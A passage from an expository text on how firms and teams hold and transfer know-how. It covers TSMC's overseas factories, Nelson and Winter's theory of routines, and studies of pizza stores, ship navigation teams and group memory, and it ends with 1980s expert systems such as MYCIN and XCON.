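TSMC's factory in Kumamoto, Japan, provides a partial comparison. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the factory had also begun volume production in late 2024, with very good yields. It makes older and simpler chips, so it was an easier test. Wei attributed a delay in the company's expansion there to traffic.

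TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that the need to transfer know-how made the move expensive but did not prevent it. TSMC waited until the process was mature, then sent a thousand people who knew how to run it. A group that large could have brought whole teams' ways of working as well as individual skills, so it is unclear from this case which mattered more.

Wei still seems to think that a building and equipment are not enough. TSMC has discussed working with Terafab, a chip project that Elon Musk is planning in Texas. According to Observer, Wei said in October 2026 that other ownership arrangements were possible, but that TSMC would have to operate any factory they shared. Operating the factory would also help TSMC protect its trade secrets, so it isn't clear how much of his reasoning is about know-how.

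A better test is coming in Arizona, where many of the Taiwanese engineers' three-year assignments are almost over, though TrendForce reports that TSMC may try to extend some of them. Whether yields stay high after the engineers leave will show if the remaining staff have learned what they need or if much of the knowledge has gone back to Taiwan.

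## Routines as a firm's memory

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the American economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that most of a firm's working knowledge lies in its routines. A routine is a regular pattern of action that several members carry out together and repeat without planning it each time. Intel's Copy Exactly! method relied on a similar idea about where a factory's knowledge lies.

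Nelson and Winter argued against the usual economic model, in which a firm chooses the most profitable option from a well-defined list of things it can do. They thought this model left out how a firm becomes able to do those things.

### Skills as the model

Nelson and Winter began their account of routines with individual skills. When a skilled person works, finishing one step sets off the next, and he makes most of the choices along the way without noticing them. A typist who can type "through" without thinking has to slow down for "hguorht", although the letters are the same. A driver who sets out for the hardware store on a Saturday may find himself on the road to work.

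Nelson and Winter give three reasons why skilled people can't fully describe what they do. The first is speed, since a tennis serve is over before anyone could talk a player through it. The second is that people often don't know why their methods work. A swimmer may stay afloat by keeping extra air in his lungs without realizing it, and he may depend on conditions he has never noticed. The third is that language is linear, so a description that covers every detail tends to obscure how the details fit together.

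They add that the cost of putting knowledge into words often matters more than whether it could be done in principle. In emergencies, people on the ground have talked someone who was not a pilot through landing a small plane by radio. Hardly anybody would go to that much trouble to describe an ordinary job, so a firm may have a lot of tacit knowledge only because writing it down isn't worth the expense.

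Nelson and Winter treat routines as the skills of an organization. Senior managers usually ignore the details of a routine, as a typist ignores her fingers, and step in when something goes wrong or needs to change. The comparison has limits, because no manager controls a company as closely as a brain controls a body. They conclude that organizations are worse than individuals at improvising. An organization without the right routine may fail to produce even the awkward response that a person without the right skill might make to a new situation.

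### An order crosses four desks

Suppose a small firm sells spare parts for pumps, and four people handle each order. Ruth opens the post and puts orders from new customers in red folders and the rest in blue ones. When Omar gets a red folder, he asks the customer to pay in advance. He stamps each folder once the order can go ahead. Greta takes the stamped folders to the storeroom, finds the parts and puts them in a crate. Paul packs whatever is in the crates, and at four o'clock he carries the parcels to the van.

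None of them needs to understand the whole process. Omar doesn't have to know where the parts are, and Paul may never have heard of payment in advance. They need to have the skills for their own jobs and know which signal calls for which action. Nelson and Winter call all such signals messages, even when nobody is giving an instruction. In this office, the messages include a folder's colour, a stamp, a full crate and the time.

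Now suppose Ruth retires, and her equally skilled replacement comes from a company that used red folders for regular customers. Omar starts asking regular customers to pay in advance and sends parts to strangers on credit. Everyone can still do their own job, but Omar and the replacement take a red folder to mean different things.

The missing knowledge was explicit enough that a note on the wall would solve this problem, and one person could easily have learned it. But a large firm depends on a vast number of these links, and many are harder to write down. Nelson and Winter mention an employee who decides what to do first partly by how panicked or furious each request sounds.

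Nelson and Winter accept that most of the information behind a firm's routines is in the memories of individual members, but they argue that one person's knowledge may be useless without someone else's. A worker who knows the hand signal for lowering a load a little more can't use it unless the crane operator knows it too. They also count files, equipment and the layout of the workplace as part of the firm's memory, so a fire can destroy information as well as property. Their account doesn't depend on whether a group can literally know anything.

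### Remembering by doing

Nelson and Winter claim, with some qualifications, that organizations "remember by doing". A lathe operator may know how to drive a truck, cook breakfast or machine a part that the firm stopped selling three years ago. As long as the firm's work stays the same, his colleagues have no reason to remember that he has these skills, and he may get rusty. Knowledge that the firm uses every day stays fresh through use. By this reasoning, when the agency stopped producing Fogbank, it also stopped the activity that had been preserving the knowledge of how to make it.

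The theory implies that a firm can remember a complicated process more easily than many rarely used ones. Adding people lets a firm do more complicated work at any one time, since each person has to remember only one job. But if the firm wants a special response to an event that happens every few years, the same people have to remember their parts after a long gap. Drills can help, but they cost money and are poorer practice than the real work.

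Losing one person can also change a routine. Perhaps only one salesman knows which customers like to talk about golf, or only one mechanic knows what to do when a certain machine vibrates. The replacement has to work much of this out from what the previous person left behind and from colleagues in neighbouring jobs, who may use the opportunity to hand over tasks they dislike. Nelson and Winter call the result a mutation. They expect most accidental mutations to do harm, because a change that looks sensible in one job can cause trouble in another.

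### Routine as a truce

The account so far assumes that people do what their jobs require, but Nelson and Winter recognized that employees have conflicting interests and described a routine as a truce between them. For example, office hours may officially run from nine to five, while everyone accepts that little work gets done before 9:30 or after 4:45. Supervisors check on employees about as often as employees expect, and employees complain about as much as usual.

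Nobody writes down all the terms of such a truce. A manager who suddenly enforced the official hours might disrupt work that depends on the unofficial ones. Employees may also resist a harmless improvement because it looks like an attempt to take something from them. An accurate written procedure could therefore leave out part of why the work gets done, and a firm that copied it would still have to negotiate its own truce.

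This part of the theory makes it harder to tell why a routine doesn't change. Staff may not know a better way of working, or they may know one and think that proposing it would start a fight.

### Copying and competition

Nelson and Winter distinguish a firm copying its own routine at a new site from a competitor trying to imitate it from outside. The firm can use the original as a template. Each new employee can learn a job from the person who does it now, so nobody has to understand the whole system. A competitor can't go back to the original when something goes wrong, but it may still succeed if the product is a new combination of standard parts, or if it hires the right people.

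Having a template to copy doesn't guarantee success. Nelson and Winter quote Polanyi's account of a machine for blowing light bulbs that he saw in Hungary. An identical machine was working well in Germany, but for a year the Hungarian one failed to produce a single flawless bulb. They also suggest that moving a few experienced people can spare the new site a lot of learning and do little harm to the old one.

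Competition can then favour some routines over others. A profitable firm can afford to copy its routine, while an unprofitable one eventually has to shrink or find another way to work. Suppose two firms start out the same size, and one grows by 10% a year while the other shrinks by 5%. After ten years their sizes are

1.10¹⁰ ≈ 2.59 and 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

times what they were. The growing firm now does about 81% of the two firms' combined business, so most of that business uses the better routine, although neither firm has learned anything new. This only works if routines stay fairly stable and firms can copy them reasonably well. If a routine changed completely every year, last year's profits would say little about whether it deserved to spread.

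### Two players and six cards

In *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* (1994), Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan studied how a routine forms by having pairs of people play a card game. The game uses the two, three and four of hearts and of clubs, and the players have to get the two of hearts onto a target space. One player can swap a card with the one on the target only if the two cards are the same colour, and the other only if they have the same number.

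If the four of clubs is on the target, neither player can finish alone, because one can't change the colour and the other can't change the number. They have two short routes:

- four of clubs → four of hearts → two of hearts
- four of clubs → two of clubs → two of hearts

The easier route depends on where the other cards are. Egidi (1995) replicated the experiment in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour* and explains that the players have to discover their own sub-goals and also coordinate with each other. Holding the four of hearts, for example, is useful only if your partner is ready to follow it with the two.

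Cohen and Bacdayan found that the pairs developed interlocking patterns of play with the main characteristics of organizational routines. They argued that each player stored one part of the pattern in procedural memory, which is memory for how to do things. People use this memory fairly automatically and have trouble putting it into words. It covers physical skills, such as riding a bicycle, and mental ones, such as rearranging an equation without reciting the rules of algebra.

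If Cohen and Bacdayan are right, a routine is spread across several people's memories, and each person would struggle to describe even their own part. This would help explain why routines are fast and reliable but hard for outsiders to describe. It would also explain why people sometimes apply a routine where it doesn't fit. A pair of card players used to going through the four of hearts might keep looking for it when the two of clubs was already available.

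Neither player can win the game alone, but only because of its rules. One person allowed to make both players' moves could presumably learn to win. The players also had no bosses and no jobs to protect, so the experiment is better evidence of how people remember a routine than of how a company maintains a truce.

### How quickly pizza shops forget

If firms remember their routines by carrying them out, they should forget them when they carry them out less often. Darr, Argote and Epple looked for this effect in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (1995), using a year and a half of weekly data from 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania. The stores were franchises of the same corporation but had ten different owners. The researchers found that the cost of making a pizza fell significantly as stores gained experience, but that the knowledge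 behind this improvement decayed rapidly.

Researchers can estimate this kind of decay by treating experience as a stock that shrinks a little each week. If a store makes q pizzas in week t, its stock of experience K is

K(t) = λ × K(t − 1) + q(t)

where λ is the share of last week's stock that survives. If λ is 1, the store forgets nothing, and K is the number of pizzas it has ever made. Researchers then look for the value of λ that best accounts for changes in the store's costs.

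Consider a hypothetical store that makes 1,000 pizzas a week and retains 90% of its experience from one week to the next (λ = 0.9). Its stock of experience levels off at 1,000 / (1 − 0.9) = 10,000 pizzas, or ten weeks' worth, however long it stays open. If it then closes for ten weeks, it keeps 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of that stock. At this rate of forgetting, a store that has been open for twenty years has almost no advantage in experience over one that has been open for two.

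Darr and colleagues also found that knowledge spread between stores with the same owner but not between stores with different owners. This is striking because the franchise stores all sold much the same food under the same name. The corporation apparently didn't tell its franchisees everything useful that individual stores had learned. Stores with the same owner may have shared managers or talked to each other more, much as personal contact helped laboratories learn to build lasers. An owner also had reason to share a good idea among their own stores, but might have preferred to keep it from other owners.

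The study measured knowledge through costs, so it can't show exactly what knowledge the stores lost. People may have lost skills they weren't using, or experienced staff may have left. Only the first explanation fits the comparison between a routine and a rusty skill, though Nelson and Winter expected both.

### Why good practice stays where it is

In *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, Szulanski (1996) says he frequently found comparable units within the same large company whose performance differed by a factor of two, and sometimes by up to ten. Managers usually blamed motivation, such as jealousy between divisions or a reluctance to use ideas from elsewhere, and Szulanski wanted to know whether they were right.

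He surveyed eight companies, including Chevron, AT&T Paradyne and Rank Xerox, about 122 attempts to transfer 38 practices between units. He asked the companies to choose practices that required many people to coordinate, so that the study would be about routines and not individual skills. For each transfer, he sent questionnaires to the unit that already used the practice, the unit adopting it and a third party. He got 271 back, a response rate of 61%.

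The questionnaires asked how difficult the transfer had been at each stage, and about nine possible barriers. Szulanski then calculated which weighted combination of barriers best matched a weighted combination of the difficulties. The correlation between the two was 0.87. The weights show how much each barrier contributed:

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| The receiving unit lacks the background to absorb the knowledge | 0.53 |
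| Nobody is sure why the practice works | 0.34 |
| The two units have a distant or difficult relationship | 0.33 |
| The receiving unit lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| The wider organization gives little support | 0.10 |
| The practice has no proven record | 0.09 |
| The receiving unit doubts the source's reliability | 0.09 |
| The source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| The receiving unit is poor at making new practices permanent | −0.25 |

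Szulanski argued that the three largest barriers all concern knowledge and matter more than motivation. He concluded that organizations may fail to use what they already know "because they do not know how to", more than because they don't want to. He recommended putting less effort into incentives alone and more into helping units learn, improving relations between them and working out why practices succeed.

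The negative weight was a surprise, since it means that units that were better at keeping practices going had more trouble with the transfer. Szulanski suggests this may be because these units were still good at keeping their old routines, as he surveyed them only four to eight months after they had started using the new practice. If so, a firm's memory can make learning harder, because people have to abandon one routine before they can settle into another.

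Szulanski's main conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the correlation suggests. Because of missing answers, the main analysis used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires. The same three barriers ranked highest in a second analysis of 142, but Szulanski warns that the sample may be too small to give stable weights for the others. He also had trouble finding abandoned transfers, which may have failed for different reasons. All eight companies were actively trying to share good practice, so motivation may have been a smaller problem for them than elsewhere. He also counts a difficult relationship between two units as a knowledge barrier, although it could itself be a reason for not wanting to cooperate.

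### Is "routine" too vague to test?

Nelson and Winter said they used "routine" very flexibly, to mean a repeated pattern of activity across a whole organization, one person's skill, or the smooth running of either. Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) list several ways scholars have thought about routines, including as computer programs, basic elements of decision-making, truces and genetic material. These descriptions don't all refer to the same thing, since a truce exists only while people keep to it, whereas a computer program can exist without anyone running it.

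A vague definition of "routine" can make explanations circular. If any regular behaviour counts as a routine, saying that a firm behaves regularly because of its routines explains nothing. Critics have also complained that the theory does not explain well enough how individuals' choices produce a routine.

*Routines and Other Recurring Action Patterns of Organizations* (Cohen, Burkhart and colleagues, 1996), a report by a working group that included Winter, distinguishes a routine from the behaviour it produces. It defines a routine as an ability to repeat a performance in some context, which an organization has learned under selective pressure. This excludes some regular behaviour, such as everyone leaving the building when it gets dark. Researchers therefore need some evidence of how a pattern came about before they can identify it as a routine.

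Nelson and Winter, with two colleagues, also answered the charge in *Applying Organizational Routines in understanding organizational change* (Becker, Lazaric and colleagues, 2005), which proposes ways to use the concept in empirical research. Another approach is to build a computer model, which requires a precise definition. In *Dynamics of Performing and Remembering Organizational Routines*, Miller, Choi and Pentland (2012) simulated routines as sequences of tasks that networks of people repeat. They gave the simulated people separate memories for how to do things, for facts and for who knows what, and studied how each kind affected the way routines form and adapt. A simulation can show that the theory is consistent, but testing whether it is true requires data from real firms.

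Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland raised a different objection in a 2003 article, arguing that stability is the wrong thing to emphasize because people change routines as they perform them. They distinguished the "ostensive" aspect of a routine, people's general idea of how it goes, from the "performative" aspect, what particular people do on a particular day. (This is not the same as Collins's ostensive knowledge.) The general idea guides each performance, but people also improvise, and their improvisations can change the general idea.

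The pump-parts office could easily change this way. Omar might start asking for advance payment from a regular customer who often pays late. Ruth notices and begins putting that customer's orders in red folders. After a few months, a red folder means a customer who has to pay first, rather than a new customer. The manual is now wrong, although nobody decided to change the procedure and every order went out as usual.

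Nelson and Winter had allowed for some of this, since they expected routines to mutate and thought a routine could contain many choices. They differ from Feldman and Pentland mainly on how often people change routines on purpose and how often the changes help. Nelson and Winter thought organizations mostly resist such changes, because nobody understands the whole system well enough to predict their effects. Feldman and Pentland regard change as an ordinary part of performing a routine. Both views could be right about different workplaces. A chip factory that requires two experiments before anyone can change how people load a furnace leaves much less room for improvisation than an office with coloured folders.

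## A ship's navigation team and other groups with a shared memory

In *Cognition in the Wild*, Edwin Hutchins (1995), a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued that a group can have cognitive abilities that differ from those of its members. This is a stronger claim than saying that four people may share an office routine none of them fully understands, since one person could usually learn all four jobs. Hutchins's main evidence came from the navigation team of a US Navy helicopter carrier, which he called the Palau.

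Hutchins had boarded another Navy ship in 1980 to study what its steam plant operators knew. He became interested in navigation after spending most of a day on the bridge as the ship traveled to Seattle. He was an experienced ocean navigator. He and his colleague Colleen Seifert later watched and recorded teams at work on several ships.

### One position fix

On the open sea, one person usually does all the navigation. When the Palau entered or left port, a team of up to ten people fixed its position about every three minutes. *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996), a set of reviews of Hutchins's book, describes the steps:

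1. At a signal over the intercom, two observers, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks that the team has already chosen. Each observer looks through an alidade, a telescopic sight that also shows a scale driven by the gyrocompass, and reads off the landmark's bearing, which is its direction in degrees from north.
2. The observers report these numbers to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
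3. The plotter sets each bearing on a hoey, a tool like a protractor with an arm, and draws a line on the chart from the landmark. The ship is where the three lines meet.
4. Meanwhile, another member of the team measures the depth of the water, which the others can compare with the depth on the chart.

No one on a ship's navigation team is ever aware of everything the team is doing. An observer has to recognize the landmark and read the scale at the right moment, but doesn't need to know where the ship is, and the plotter doesn't need to see the landmark. The navigator and an assistant supervise and compare the result with other readings, such as radar.

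Two bearing lines are enough to give a ship's position, so the team plots a third to reveal mistakes. In practice the three lines form a small triangle instead of meeting at a point. Suppose an observer misreads the bearing of a lighthouse 4,000 yards away by 10 degrees. The plotter's line will pass about 700 yards from the ship's true position (4,000 × sin 10° ≈ 695). The triangle will then be obviously too big, so the plotter can tell that something is wrong without having seen the lighthouse.

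The team relies on its instruments and chart for part of the work. Hutchins argued that such tools replace a hard problem with one that people are better at, such as lining up an edge with a mark, rather than making anyone's mental abilities more powerful. In *Enaction, imagination, and insight*, he gives the example of the three-minute rule, which navigators use to work out a ship's speed. A nautical mile is about 2,000 yards, and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour. A ship that covers 1,200 yards in three minutes would therefore cover 24,000 yards, or about 12 nautical miles, in an hour. The navigator only has to drop the last two digits of 1,200 to get 12 knots.

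People who never set foot on the ship also contribute. The sociologist Bruno Latour, one of the reviewers in the symposium, pointed out that the people who make the charts put some of the landmarks there. Traditional Micronesian navigators work without charts, and much more of the work takes place in one navigator's head. They judge their progress by how islands beside their route line up with the stars, and they picture islands that are out of sight or even imaginary.

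So far, the Palau is a clear example of dispersed knowledge but a weak example of group-held knowledge. Navigating the ship in harbour took a team because one person could not stand on both sides of it and plot a new position every three minutes, but the team's senior members understood every job.

### How the team catches mistakes

Seifert and Hutchins report in *Learning from Error* that the navigation teams made surprisingly many mistakes but caught and corrected virtually all of them. Someone who saw only the finished plot would not have suspected how many mistakes they had made.

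Seifert and Hutchins explain this partly by the order in which sailors learn the work. Novices start by taking bearings, then move on to jobs that use the bearings. A plotter who receives a bad number has therefore usually done the job that produced it and can guess what went wrong, a benefit that nobody seems to have planned.

In one example, a ship was directly west of its harbour at noon, and somebody asked a novice how much farther west it could go and still be back by 1600. He measured how far it could travel in four hours and marked that distance from the harbour. A more experienced sailor saw at once that this was wrong. If the ship's speed was 10 knots and it was already 20 miles out, for instance, the novice's point would have been 40 miles out, and the ship would have reached it at 1400 and got home at 1800. Returning from the noon position would take two of the four available hours,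 so the ship should spend half of the remaining two going west and turn back at 1300, 30 miles out.

This overlapping knowledge also helps the team keep working through the Navy's frequent changes of personnel. But people who are watching for others' mistakes have less attention for their own work. Some ships have one qualified navigator check the others and do none of the calculations, although that person could otherwise have helped with them.

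### When the gyrocompass failed

The episode that best supports Hutchins's claim began when a ship entering harbour had an engineering breakdown that disabled its gyrocompass. The naval training text *Gyrocompass Error* explains that a single power failure can do this. Navigators then fall back on the magnetic compass, which needs no electricity.

Without the gyrocompass, the observers could measure only the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow, called the relative bearing. Somebody had to turn this into a true bearing before the plotter could use it:

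true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

Deviation corrects for the effect of the ship's metal on the compass, and variation for the difference between magnetic and true north. With made-up figures, the sum might be 40 + 350 + 2 + 14 = 406 degrees. Subtracting a full circle of 360 degrees gives a bearing of 046.

Working out the three bearings separately takes nine additions per fix. But the last three terms in each sum are the same for every landmark while the ship holds its course. If someone adds those terms once (two additions) and then adds each relative bearing to the total (three more), the team needs only five additions.

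In *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, Hutchins (1991) describes how the team went through a rather chaotic period of trying different ways to do the sums and share them out, then settled into a stable arrangement that a good designer might have chosen. The members had thought consciously about parts of it, but Hutchins concluded that they had not planned how to divide the calculation. Each person had adapted to what seemed to be the immediate demands of his own job. In Hutchins's view, the organization discovered the solution before any of the participants did.

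A ship's navigation team could adopt a method that neither the plotter nor the recorder planned. A plotter who is too busy to correct the compass heading might ask the recorder for it. The recorder, expecting him to ask again soon, might keep the total written down. They would then be using the five-addition method, although the plotter was trying to save time and the recorder to save himself some trouble.

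For a while, the team may have been following a procedure that none of its members could have described. This is the most direct evidence of group-level knowledge in Hutchins's work, but it comes from one emergency on one ship. It also depends on his judgement that the men had not thought about the procedure, and people don't always say what they are thinking. Even if he was right, a colleague could have pieced the procedure together by asking each man what he was doing.

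The sociologist Graham Button objected to describing a team as a computing machine. Button (1997), in *Book Review*, praised Hutchins's account of the sailors' work but argued that it would be no less convincing without that description. Sociologists already had other explanations of how people coordinate, such as shared rules. Button seems right that the account of the breakdown doesn't depend on the description. But treating the team as a system that processes information led Hutchins and Seifert to ask where errors enter, who can see them and who knows enough to fix them, and a ship's captain could use the answers.

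### Remembering who knows what

A group can also know more than any one of its members in a simpler way, which the American psychologist Daniel Wegner called transactive memory and studied especially in couples. One partner may remember the family's birthdays, and the other may remember when the car needs a service. Each can use what the other remembers, as long as they know whom to ask.

Suppose three people have to remember a procedure with 30 steps, and each can hold 15. If they all remember the same 15, the group knows half the procedure. If each remembers a random half, there is a one in eight chance that all three will forget any given step, so on average they will know about 26. If they agree on who remembers what, they can cover all 30 steps and have two people know each of 15 of them.

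Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group-Performance*, tested whether groups develop this kind of memory when they learn together. They taught people to assemble a transistor radio, some in groups and others alone. A week later, everyone worked in same-gender groups of three. Those who had trained in groups kept the same partners, while those who had trained alone joined new groups. Each group had to recall the procedure, then build a radio.

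The groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and built better radios. To find out why, the researchers analysed videotapes of the groups at work for three signs of transactive memory: whether members specialized in different parts of the task, how smoothly they coordinated and how far they trusted each other's knowledge of radios. Differences in these signs accounted for most of the benefit of training together. Lewis and Herndon (2011) reviewed later laboratory and workplace studies and reported that groups with stronger transactive memory consistently perform better.

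The original experiment could not fully separate transactive memory from familiarity, because the people who had trained alone were also new to each other. In later experiments with the same task, Moreland and his colleagues trained people in groups and then reshuffled them, and the advantage of group training disappeared. In another experiment, people who trained alone but received written information about each other's skills did about as well as groups that had trained together.

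Reshuffling the groups destroyed useful knowledge, even though nobody had forgotten how to build a radio. But a sheet of paper could supply much of that knowledge, so it was not very tacit. People who have worked together for years on a harder task may know things about each other that could not be written down so briefly.

### Simon and the individual view

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon published the best-known statement of the opposing view in 1991, in the same issue of the journal *Organization Science* as Hutchins's article about the breakdown. "All learning takes place inside individual human heads," he wrote. In his view, an organization can learn only if its members learn something or if it takes on new members who know something it didn't. He still thought organizations mattered, because what one member learns depends heavily on what the others know, and this can have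 effects nobody would predict from studying people in isolation.

Other management scholars have developed his position. Robert Grant argued in 1996 that individuals create knowledge and that the firm's main role is to apply it. Teppo Felin and William Hesterly argued in 2007 that scholars who credit a firm with collective knowledge should first check what its members brought with them. A company's unusual skill at designing drugs, for example, may come simply from hiring unusually good chemists rather than from a collective capability.

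Simon could easily explain what happened on the ship by saying that the recorder and the plotter learned different habits that happened to fit together. Hutchins would probably accept this, since he did not deny that people have thoughts, but he objected to where psychologists look for intelligence. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, he repeats his charge that cognitive science made a basic category error by treating the abilities of a person working with other people and tools as properties of whatever is inside that person's head.

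This dispute is partly about words, because both men could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether to call the result the team's knowledge. Their more useful disagreement is about whether someone who had tested every member separately could predict what the group could do.

### Changing the people, the place or the tools

One way to test whether a group has knowledge that no single member possesses is to replace its members and see whether its performance changes. Navigation teams regularly survive having their members replaced one at a time, but the people who stay teach each newcomer, so Simon would expect the team to survive too. Replacing everyone at once with equally skilled strangers is a better test. The radio experiments came close to this, and the strangers did worse.

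That result counts against the idea that a group's ability is just the sum of its members' separate skills at the task. It does not refute Simon, who could say that each member of the original group also held, in their own head, knowledge about two particular people.

Moving a whole team to a new site would show how much it had depended on its surroundings. If a navigation team did just as well on an unfamiliar ship with the same instruments, its members must have brought the knowledge they needed with them. TSMC's move to Arizona was not a clean test, because the company also brought its own process and many of its usual contractors.

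When the gyrocompass broke, the same people, with the same skills and knowledge of each other, struggled for a time with a job they had been doing routinely. Part of the team's ability had depended on an instrument that did the additions for them. This is harder to reconcile with Simon's view than the radios are, unless "knowledge" covers only what people have learned, not what their equipment does.

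The strongest version of the claim, which Hutchins put forward only as a possibility, is that some mental functions of a group "can never be internalized by any individual". None of these tests supports it. To confirm it, researchers would need to find a task that a team can do but one person could never learn to do, even with all the instruments and unlimited time. Fixing a ship's position is not such a task, since navigators do it alone whenever they are far enough from land.

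## Expert systems of the 1980s

If Simon was right that everything an organization knows is in its members' heads, someone could in principle question the members one at a time and write down the answers. Computer scientists tried this with individual experts in the 1970s and 1980s, in the first large attempt to move experts' knowledge into machines. They turned what the experts told them into if-then rules and built programs, called expert systems, that applied the rules to give advice.

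Its best-known advocate was Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had been Simon's student. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), interviewer Nils Nilsson introduced him as the "father of expert systems". Feigenbaum thought that a program's performance depended much more on how much knowledge of its subject it contained than on the general methods of reasoning that earlier researchers had mostly looked for.

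### How a rule-based system works

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base contains the rules, and a separate program, the inference engine, applies them. Suppose a firm that repairs pumps has three rules:

1. If the motor hums and the shaft does not turn, then the shaft is jammed.
2. If the shaft is jammed and the pump has stood idle for more than a month, then the cause is probably rust.
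3. If the cause is probably rust, then apply oil and wait an hour before trying again.

A mechanic types in that the motor hums, the shaft does not turn and the pump has stood idle for six weeks. The engine compares these facts with the conditions of every rule. Only rule 1 matches, so the engine adds "the shaft is jammed" to the list of facts. Rule 2 now matches and adds rust to the list, and rule 3 then produces the advice.

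The engine can also work backwards. It starts from a possible conclusion, such as rust, looks for rules that would establish it and prompts the mechanic for any facts those rules need. Either way, it can display the rules it used, so an expert can see where bad advice came from. The firm can add a fourth rule without rewriting the engine, and a soup company could use the same engine with rules about soup.

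### Feigenbaum's bottleneck

The people who obtained the rules called themselves knowledge engineers. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, described their work as the art of applying AI research to problems that require experts' knowledge. They usually interviewed an expert, built a rough prototype, showed the expert its errors, revised the rules and repeated the process.

One of the best records of this procedure comes from Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker. Digital let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Employees had to check that each order was complete and work out where every part should go. The company had tried several times to automate this with ordinary software and failed.

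In *The Formative Years*, John McDermott recounts how he built a rule-based program at Carnegie Mellon University to do the job. In December 1978, he spent several days at Digital with an engineer who had already divided the task into smaller ones, and he came home with two manuals, which he used to write a prototype of about 250 rules. The prototype could handle simple orders but made mistakes on complex ones. From those mistakes, he guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed.

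He then showed its results to Digital's experts. When an expert found a fault, they discussed when the program's action was wrong and what it should have done instead. The fault usually reminded the expert of related cases, so one conversation could produce several rules. By September 1979, the program had about 750 rules. Handling special situations had taken twice as many rules as the basic task.

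McDermott concluded that the experts could apparently supply this knowledge only when the program's mistakes showed them what was missing. In Collins's terms, much of it was probably relational, meaning that the experts could state it but nothing had prompted them to.

Feigenbaum called knowledge acquisition, the step of getting an expert's knowledge into a program, the bottleneck. Engineers could reuse an inference engine, and computers were getting cheaper, but every new subject required many hours of conversation with an expert. Experts usually had other work to do, and faster computers did little to shorten the conversations.

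### MYCIN and the physicians

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. It worked backwards from possible conclusions, and its rules had numbers showing how strongly the evidence supported each conclusion. If two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths of 0.6 and 0.4, MYCIN combined them as

0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76

so the second rule closed 40% of the gap that the first had left.

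In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the program on ten difficult meningitis cases. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists and three less senior people each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved.

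| Source of the prescriptions | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases accepted by most evaluators | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Patients' own physicians | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of 80 and the best specialist received 50, so the test is better evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it surpassed them. The test also used only ten cases, a limitation Yu and colleagues acknowledged.

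No set of prescriptions scored above 65% for acceptability, partly because the eight evaluators disagreed with each other. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had. The other four wanted a second drug as well and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use. The test had left open whether physicians would accept it, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible for its advice.

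### XCON at Digital

Digital renamed McDermott's program XCON and tested it on 50 recent orders. Six experts found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and the company started using it in January 1980. But from May to the end of the year, employees reported problems with about 40% of orders. The causes were split fairly evenly among wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, data entry errors, and confusion by the person reporting the problem. Wrong or missing rules therefore affected roughly 16% of orders (two-fifths of 40%). McDermott attributed the problems to the program having still processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

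Some of the necessary knowledge was explicit but dispersed. XCON needed eight to ten facts about each of 420 components, and Digital did not keep them all in one place. Collecting them took about three months of one person's work.

Other knowledge concerned how the factories worked. XCON added any parts that were missing from an order, which was one of the main reasons for building it. In July 1980, a factory manager complained that adding the parts made XCON less useful. When an order was incomplete, his staff assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest. This shocked McDermott, who had learned how to configure a computer but not what the factory did with an incomplete order.

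After a rewrite cut the program to about 500 rules, it grew to 850 by December 1980. Only about 100 of the new rules filled gaps that the problem reports had revealed. The other 250 or so gave the program new abilities, such as planning where to put the cabinets in a customer's room.

The program kept growing after Digital took over the work. Stephen Polit reports in *R1 And Beyond* that it had 2,500 rules a few years later. Soloway (1987) reports in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that it had 6,200 after seven years, and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, so Digital developed a new programming language for its successor.

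By 1986, XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, which puts the savings at $25 million a year. Digital claimed about $40 million, according to a page from the University of Auckland. The two figures may refer to different years, and both presumably came from the company. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, so any estimate of savings that left it out would be too high.

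Digital's engineers also lacked the skills to maintain XCON, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could do it themselves. Digital later trained maintainers with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Writing down one group's expertise had created a new kind of expertise, and people learned much of it by working with those who already had it.

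### A soup engineer and a cookie chain

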